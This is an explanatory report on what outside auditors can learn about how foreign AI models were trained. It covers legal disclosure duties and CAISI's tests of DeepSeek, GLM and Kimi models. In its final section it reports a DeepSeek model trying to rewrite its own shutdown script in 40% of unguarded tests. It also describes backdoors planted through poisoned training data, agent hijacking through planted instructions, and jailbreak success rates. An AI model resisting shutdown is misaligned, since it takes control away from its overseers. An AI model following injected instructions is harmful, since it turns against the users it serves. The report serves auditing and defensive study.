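# Auditing foreign AI models: what outsiders can establish about how a model was trained

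## What an audit of a foreign model is asked to settle

An audit of a foreign AI model is an examination meant to support or refute a stated claim about the model. The auditor is someone other than the developer, and the developer answers to another country's law. Governments, companies and researchers all carry out such audits, usually to inform a decision. Typically, a company has downloaded a capable model for free from a public website and, before letting customers use it, wants to know what the developer trained it to do.

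Several American companies have faced this decision with Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Airbnb and DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, customers could not tell from the product's name that they were using a foreign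 model. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated the three companies with the House Select Committee on China, warned in November 2026 that a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The most recent usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, handled 78% of the platform's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are Chinese, and they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to a Chinese news account of the same data, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Closed models, which customers can reach only through the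 developer's or a partner's service, still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform. OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own machines, as Yicai Global noted in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, so Airbnb's use of Qwen on its own servers would not appear in them.

Download counts support the same conclusion, though they have different weaknesses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American ones 723 million. Chinese models were also the basis for 70% of the new derivatives (adapted versions) in February. Automated software inflates such counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download. Developers'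 own numbers need checking too. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, but Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Outsiders could catch that discrepancy because a third party logs downloads, whereas normally nobody outside the developer keeps a log of training.

### What the downloaded file contains

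The download consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces in response to an input. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that developers rarely publish the training data or training code with the weights. Unlike ordinary open-weight releases, those from the American research institute Ai2 (2026) also include the training data, the proportions in which it was mixed, and copies of the weights from intermediate points in training.

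Developers produce the weights in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It changes each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text but is not yet a helpful assistant.

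In fine-tuning, the developer continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the program shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from software that checks whether code runs, or from a second model that imitates human ratings. An unusual behaviour can enter at any of these stages. A model may avoid a political topic because the pretraining text avoided it, because the fine-tuning examples included refusals to discuss it, or because the scoring rule penalised answers that mentioned it.

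Every stage of training alters the same set of numbers, called weights, and the finished file holds only the accumulated result. It contains no record of which document moved which weight, or in what order. This is the main difference from conventional software, where a reviewer with the source code can search for a line that treats users in one country differently. In a neural network, the equivalent rule could be spread over a great many weights, each of which also contributes to unrelated behaviours and none of which is labelled. Models now regularly exceed tens of billions of parameters, as a commentary in War on the Rocks observed, and nobody can easily inspect that many numbers for anomalies. Researchers can recover parts of the structure, but nothing close to a full list of what a model will do.

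### Five claims that need separate evidence

A company that asks what a developer trained a model to do may have any of five claims in mind. Suppose the company is worried about political history, particularly the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

- Capability: can the model give an accurate account of the events at all?
- Usual behaviour: how often does it do so when ordinary users ask?
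- Conditional behaviour: does the answer change under some hidden condition, for instance when the request appears to come from a journalist?
- Training history: which texts, and which other models' outputs, went into the model?
- Intent: did the developer, or an official directing the developer, want this result?

Public debate often conflates these. The two chairmen's letters opening the congressional inquiry, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026), cite tests in which leading Chinese models repeated narratives approved by the Chinese Communist Party far more often than comparable American models did. That is a finding about usual behaviour. The letters also warn of dependence on models "shaped by PRC strategic objectives", which is a claim about intent. The test results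 are compatible with that claim, but they are equally compatible with a developer having trained on a heavily censored web without considering the effect. The think tank CNAS (2026), which is no less worried about Chinese systems than the chairmen, holds that widespread adoption can embed party ideology and security vulnerabilities abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

A company choosing a customer-service model often does not need to know whether the developer slanted the model's answers on purpose. A measured rate of bad answers may be enough. Intent matters more when the auditor has to predict behaviour that no one has tested, because a developer who planted one slant might have hidden another, while a developer who produced it by accident has no particular reason to have done so. Intent also matters to a government considering penalties.

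### Why a clean result proves less than a bad one

An auditor who gets a harmful answer from a model has shown that the model can produce it. If a thousand requests return nothing harmful, either the behaviour does not exist or the auditor has not yet tried the input that triggers it.

Statistics can put an upper limit on the fault rate for usual behaviour. If a fault occurs with probability p on requests of a certain kind, the chance of seeing no faults in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.03%. At Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 24 faults daily.

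The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and this assumption fails for conditional behaviour. A behaviour that depends on one particular phrase will never occur in a sample that lacks the phrase, however large. The auditor cannot try every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 strings of ten tokens. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the input space is so large that testers have to use heuristics to choose what to try. It adds that tests of inputs and outputs alone have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present.

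The same imbalance affects the other claims to different degrees. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because the auditor prompted it badly. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data, but it may have been there even if the model fails to reproduce it. Finding a backdoor would not establish that the developer intended it, because a stranger could have planted it by posting documents where the developer would collect them. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have shown that as few as 250 poisoned documents can create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, according to War on the Rocks.

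An auditor can refute the claim "this model never does X" with a single example, but can confirm it only within limits that the auditor must state.

### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can settle depends on access. The usual classification comes from Casper and colleagues, who took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal activity and the freedom to fine-tune it, and grey-box access covers the range in between. They also introduced "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, documentation, training data and internal test results, along with technical help from the developer. The table sets the main kinds of access against the five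 claims. In it, "records and staff" means outside-the-box access in a broad sense that includes interviews and internal correspondence.

| Claim | Black-box | White-box | Records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Successes count; failures may reflect poor prompting | Fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities | Internal test results suggest what to try |
| Usual behaviour | Rates on the requests tested | The same rates, plus evidence about internal causes | Deployment details show which requests matter |
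| Conditional behaviour | Visible only if a test includes the condition | More efficient search, still without a guarantee | Training examples may contain the condition outright |
| Training history | Indirect clues, such as memorised passages | More clues, including comparison with other models' weights | The data itself, if the records are complete |
| Intent | Inference only | Inference only | Instructions, correspondence, testimony |

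Casper and colleagues wrote with closed models in mind. As of January 2024, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had received only black-box access and limited documentation, and Casper and colleagues argued for giving them more. An auditor who downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets white-box access without needing anyone's permission. The download does not provide outside-the-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for evaluating the training data or the developer's methods. Without it, the auditor lacks most of the direct evidence about training history and intent.

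Black-box testing keeps some advantages even when the auditor has the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in auditing, treats it as the minimum for any informative audit because it works on every kind of model and records how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box tests are the best guide to behavior in practice when the model is downloaded, since the company can test the same file it will later run. With a closed service, an auditor cannot separate the model from any filters the developer has placed around it, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

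### What changes when the developer is abroad

Within one country, an auditor who lacks records may find someone with the power to demand them. For example, on 6 July 2026 DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that the company's AI code reviewer sent lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model. The two House chairmen sent a letter 25 days later, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere later supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

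According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the committees also wanted to know where the models came from, what data and techniques had gone into them, and whether developers had improved them by unauthorised distillation (training on the outputs of American models). The American companies could explain which models they had installed and how they had evaluated them, but they could hardly provide a Chinese developer's training records. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid for the models or signed any contract, so they had no contractual right to request those records. In the foreword to their final report, the chairmen list company documents, classified briefings, consultations and published research among their sources, and name no Chinese developer.

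A foreign auditor generally has no power to subpoena the developer and no right to visit the training site. Whistleblowers rarely have a safe channel either, since an engineer who knows about an undisclosed training stage would have to approach a foreign authority and might be prosecuted at home. The developer's own government may also be able to order it to change the model or to keep quiet about a change, and the auditor would see neither order. Even a sincere assurance from the developer is therefore weaker evidence than one from a domestic developer would be. These limits loosen somewhat when the developer sells services or employs people in the auditor's country and so comes under its disclosure law.

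Chinese and European auditors face the same obstacles with American developers, and if the American model is closed, they do not have the weights either. They are then limited to the tests in the table's black-box column, on terms that the developer or the US government can change. In the summer of 2026, a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and an auditor abroad who relied on ordinary access would have had to stop work. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) counts the ban among export controls on AI systems. TNW reported that Beijing has been considering restrictions on overseas access to China's best models, but these could not recall weights already downloaded abroad. An auditor who has the weights can repeat every test years later, which may be impossible with a closed service because the developer can replace the model between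 tests.

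## Finding out what the developer must disclose, and to whom

An auditor with no power to demand a developer's records can still learn which records the developer must keep. The law of the developer's own country usually determines this, and sometimes it also explains why a model behaves as it does. China, the European Union and the United States all impose some such duties, for different purposes, and little of the resulting paperwork reaches anyone abroad.

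### China: extensive records that stay with the authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued China's main regulation in July 2023. In AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

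Article 17 also requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An earlier draft required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Under Article 19, providers must explain to inspectors, on request, where their training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithms work, and must supply technical help and data. Chinese officials can therefore obtain most of what a foreign auditor would want to know about training history. The same article requires inspectors to keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not the files.

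The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory that released weights solely for users abroad would have no obligations under them. The best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do run services in China, but the Measures do not mention weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for services hosted in the country. A foreign company should not assume from this that Chinese officials examined the file it downloaded.

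The Measures give China no right to a foreign developer's records. Article 20 instead lets the Cyberspace Administration have other bodies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

### How the Chinese standard shapes a model's answers

The Measures state goals, and a national standard turns them into numbers. GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction says that it supports the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It sets out these checks:

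| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions chosen to provoke risky output | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of 31 listed risks |
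| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each of the first 17 risks, and update it every month.

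These rules affect a model at several stages of its training. The 5% limit applies to a whole source, which the standard defines as a domain name, a data supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the pages on an overseas Chinese-language news site break the content rules, the developer has to drop the entire site, including the pages that comply. A model trained this way may lack the facts about a forbidden subject altogether, in which case it would be unable to discuss the subject as well as trained to avoid it.

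The standard suggests that, later in training, developers use the question bank to optimise the model and then test it again, and fine-tune it on examples labelled for safety. The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any further processing. The model itself therefore has to produce acceptable answers, and a filter on the website alone is not enough. If the developer publishes the same weights, they include the trained behaviour. Webster likewise writes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

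To pass the two refusal tests, a model must decline at least 95% of the questions in one bank and no more than 5% of those in the other. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model's answers on these subjects must still avoid harming the national image. A developer therefore has to train a model that refuses some political questions and gives acceptable answers to others. Foreign testers find both behaviours, at rates discussed in the section on testing.

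A published standard calls for this behaviour, so an auditor should expect to see it whether or not the developer meant to target foreign customers. Finding it shows that the developer followed domestic content rules, but adds little to the case for a hidden loyalty. A slant that no Chinese rule calls for would need some other explanation.

The checks are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents and someone has poisoned 250 of them, the number that sufficed for a backdoor in research by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. A random sample of 4,000 documents then has about a 0.1% chance (4,000 × 250 / 10⁹) of including a poisoned one. The software check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but it could miss them because it looks for the listed risks and a poisoned document can read like harmless text. The standard also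 requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, but it names no detection method and sets no pass mark. Assessors check that a detection plan and records exist.

How closely companies follow these rules is uncertain. CSET's editors doubt that the stricter provisions can be enforced when Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating models so fast. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) found that China had finalised two companion standards, on data annotation and training data, in April 2025, but that the full text of neither was public by December. A research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting partners in July 2026 for a safety benchmark that will also cover 31 risks, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

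### The European Union: a regulator with power over foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Offering the weights for download can count as placing a model on the market. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, the training methods, and what the model was designed to optimise. This documentation would be among the most useful for a foreign auditor studying how a model was trained.

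Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The AI Office's template for the summary calls for a list of the top 10% of web domains the developer scraped, ranked by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. Anyone can read the summary, so an auditor could check whether a developer had left out overseas Chinese-language news sites, for example.

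The Act exempts many open-weight models from the technical documentation requirements. The exemption applies if the licence is free and open-source and the developer has published the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. Article 54, which requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there, contains a matching exemption. Neither exemption covers a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk.

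Training compute is roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission designated the model, the developer of a model that size under a suitable licence would owe the EU a copyright policy and a public summary, but no technical file and no representative. Developers of the largest recent models have the full set of duties. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

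These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91, and it can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating systemic risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's implementing regulation allows access beyond the ordinary programming interface, through other technical means and to source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations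 and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining new powers, on 24 August 2026, and included additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions concerned theft of models, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published only a sketchy training summary, or none, and the Commission wrote to those whose summary was missing. The requests are a step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies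 using new AI powers*, 2026).

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer has received such questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, but Virkkunen declined to name them.

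The Commission also has limited means of checking the replies. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify details such as compute use and test results. A Commission spokesman said in September that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a serious threat to a company selling a service in Europe, but less so to a developer that earns nothing there and has already released its weights.

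The AI Office is an unusually powerful foreign auditor of Chinese and American models. Auditors elsewhere get only the public summary, because the Act requires the Commission to keep other disclosures confidential.

### The United States: state laws about catastrophe

Congress has not passed a general disclosure law for AI developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

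California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most disclosure of any state law. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about thirty times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models used only inside the company. Both kinds of filing are exempt from public-records requests.

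A foreign auditor can read everything a developer publishes under SB 53, and the law penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the published claims carry somewhat more weight than ordinary marketing. SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose how it trained a model to handle politics or whether the model treats some users differently. A separate California law, AB 2013, comes closer to covering training history. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a general description of their datasets, including their sources, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

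New York's RAISE Act is modeled on California's SB 53 but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no auditor has learned anything from it yet. SB 53's definitions do not exempt foreign companies, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no assets or staff in the United States.

### What a government can order a developer to do

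An auditor can learn from disclosure laws what a developer has to reveal. China and the United States also have laws that can compel a company to help the state and keep that help secret.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to protect its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. The law requires intelligence work to respect lawful rights, but it does not require a court order or list the kinds of help an agency may request.

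American powers are narrower on paper, and a company can contest most of them in court. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require technical assistance and secrecy. The FBI can also issue national security letters without a judge's approval, demanding certain customer records and forbidding the recipient to mention the letter. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government withdrew when it found another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether it could force a company to alter its own product.

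None of these statutes mentions retraining a model. The Chinese wording is broad enough to cover it, and a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting. An American agency would have to stretch laws written for access to data and communications, and would probably face a company with lawyers and a sympathetic press. An auditor therefore has grounds to rate a Chinese developer's legal exposure higher, but not to conclude that anyone has used the power on a model. A developer's denial would not establish that no one has, because both countries impose secrecy duties.

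Chinese law can also prevent a willing developer from helping. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Chinese authorities applied the law to a request from the AI Office, a Chinese developer could face a fine in Europe for withholding its training records and a penalty in China for sending them.

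### What developers publish by choice

Digitimes reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, while Chinese companies tend to keep theirs private to avoid unsettling the market. It cited a South China Morning Post story in which unnamed sources said DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation without announcing it.

That contrast bears on a count from October 2026, in which SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, found that only nine of 857 Chinese model releases had a public risk assessment at launch. The count covered releases by nine leading Chinese developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026). SemiAnalysis counted only published results tied to a particular version of a model, on matters such as harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities.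 It found such results for 31 releases in all and none for 813, and Antipov does not account for the other 13. Of the nine documents available at launch, four described how the model behaved and three covered cyber or biological capabilities.

The count measures publication, so a developer that tested a model thoroughly but kept the results private would still appear among the 813. It includes no American developers, so it cannot show how far Chinese developers lag behind them. It also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Even with these limits, a company that downloads a Chinese model will almost never find the developer's own test results for that version.

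DeepSeek moved some way towards disclosure on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy treats the hosted service and the release of weights as separate decisions, each needing its own approval, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains how the company places a model in one of three tiers for each risk:

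- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release it after the applicable safety tests.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek has to carry out further analysis and apply strict safeguards.
- L3: the model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its assessment leaves a sufficient margin below the company's red lines.

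At L2 and above, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights. Its members come from DeepSeek's own management and teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The thresholds depend on what competitors have released, so a model that counts as L2 today could drop to L1 once a rival publishes a stronger one, without itself becoming any safer.

DeepSeek's most useful commitment for foreign users is to test models intended for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. About a week before the policy appeared, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. A company that downloads the weights runs the model without these guardrails unless it adds its own. But none of the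 four risk areas covers where the training data came from, and the approvals 刘 describes are internal. 刘 also doubts whether voluntary commitments will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

The table compares the position in December 2026.

| Source of the duty | What the developer must record or report | Who receives it | What a foreign auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Data sources, filtering and annotation records, test results, backdoor checks | Chinese authorities, through filing and inspection | Most of the rules, and the names of filed services |
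| EU: AI Act | Technical file (many open models exempt), copyright policy, training summary; evaluations and incident reports for systemic-risk models | AI Office; the public for the training summary | The AI Office can demand the rest; other auditors see only the summary |
| California: SB 53 and AB 2013 | Risk framework, release reports, incidents, description of datasets | The public; the state emergency office for incidents and internal-use risks | Everything published |
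| New York: RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | State regulators and the public, from January 2027 | Nothing yet |
| US federal law | No general duty | Nobody | Whatever companies volunteer |
| Voluntary policies, such as DeepSeek's | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer's own committees; the public for summaries | The published policy, usually without results for a given model |

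## Testing what the model does

Without the developer's test results, a company that downloads a foreign model has to run its own tests or rely on someone else's. The main public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI ran the evaluations discussed here before it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

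### Setting up a fair comparison

An auditor first has to choose between testing the weights and testing the developer's service. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. Running the weights avoids a hosted service's filters and unannounced updates, and keeps the developer from seeing the questions. The evaluators sent nothing to Z.ai's service and warned that tests there might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The developer's app therefore needs a separate test.

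Errors in running the weights can make a good model score poorly. Developers often serve a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. Prompts also affect results, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a template that Z.ai supplied.

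Next, the auditor needs comparison models and has to decide whether to test them with their system-level safeguards (filters that sit outside the model). When measuring capability, CAISI used versions of the American models without these filters, so that refusals would not hide ability. When measuring safeguards, it left the filters on, because ordinary customers get them. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a company hosting them itself would by default. This is a reasonable way to compare products, but it cannot establish that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than OpenAI did, because some of the American advantage may come from the filters.

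Every model should get the same questions in the same languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) turned Chinese-language news articles into open-ended questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and put them to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The questions left out names, dates and places but kept the causal content. A model that recognises a famous event from its date may give a memorised answer, so removing such details better tests how it reasons about politics.

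Models choose their words partly at random, so tests need to be repeated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Measuring how far each attempt got provides more information from the same ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5.

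Scoring also involves judgement. CAISI had other AI models grade whether an answer complied fully with a harmful request, and separately measured how much relevant detail the answer contained. The two scores can differ, because a model may agree to help and then supply nothing useful. Prompts designed to defeat GLM-5.2's refusals often made its answers less detailed.

Finally, the auditor should publish enough for others to repeat the work, but developers can train on published questions. CAISI ran into this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, V4 looked about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which included unpublished tests, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming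 language, V4 scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Private questions make memorisation less likely, but outsiders cannot inspect them. CAISI uses both public and private questions and publishes its settings.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

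The first concerned agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In a hijacking test, CAISI gives the agent a legitimate task and plants a harmful instruction in the data it will read during the task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than American frontier models. They sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, all inside a simulation. A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

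CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With one common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

No standard test for political slant existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, so CAISI wrote one. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics (i-HLS), in English and Chinese, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading narratives promoted by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models. DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to Ticong.

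These findings all describe usual behaviour on the requests CAISI chose. The hijacking and jailbreaking rates show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. Neither this weakness nor the narratives are evidence of hostile design, because both have other explanations. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, attributes the jailbreaking result to lower spending on safety training. Weak safeguards would also be an odd form of sabotage, because they help any attacker and not only the Chinese state. The content rules that DeepSeek has to follow in China can explain the narratives.

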